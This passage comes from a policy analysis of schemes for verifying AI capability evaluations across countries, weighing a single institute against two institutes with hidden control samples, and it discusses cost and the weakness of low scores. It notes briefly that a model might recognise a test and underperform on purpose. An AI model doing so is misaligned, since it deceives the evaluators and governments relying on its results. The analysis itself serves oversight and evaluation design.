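| What a third country could conclude | A respected institute found little sign of the ability | Two institutes looked, and at least one had shown that it could find a hidden ability |
| Typical failure | A weak test passes for reassurance | The answer comes too late, or both institutes share a blind spot |

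Six weeks is a long time to wait for a result if a company releases four models in seven weeks, because about three newer models could appear in the meantime. The central body could save a week by checking the institutes twice a year instead of before each assessment. If the institutes then did ten assessments a year, the two checks would add £14,000 to the cost of each, but the total cost per assessment would still fall to £118,000.

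A single control sample is also weak evidence, because an institute with no skill would pick the right copy one time in four by guessing. Two controls would reduce this to one in sixteen. The control would also be less well hidden than the IAEA's swipes. The testers know that the new model comes from the developer's servers and that the numbered copies do not, so they might test the copies more carefully. If the developer agreed, it could solve this by running the copies through the same connection as its own model.

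Both schemes would fail if the developer supplied a slightly weaker version of the model than the one it sells, or if the model recognised the test and underperformed. Two institutes that use the same software and follow the same guidance could also overlook the same thing, so a second laboratory is most useful when it works in a different way. Scheme (b) does make it harder for a government to suppress a bad result by silencing its institute, because the central body would still have the other institute's report.

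The extra checks are more useful when a model scores low. If the single institute in scheme (a) had reported that the model broke into 30 networks, a third country could have believed it fairly easily, because each break-in leaves a record that another expert can examine. A low score leaves no comparable record. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes the general point that evaluations can show that a model has an ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Even two good laboratories could report only that they had looked properly and not found the ability. A network with little money could therefore start with the cheap scheme and use the second laboratory and the control sample only to check low scores on dangerous abilities, before any government relied on those scores.
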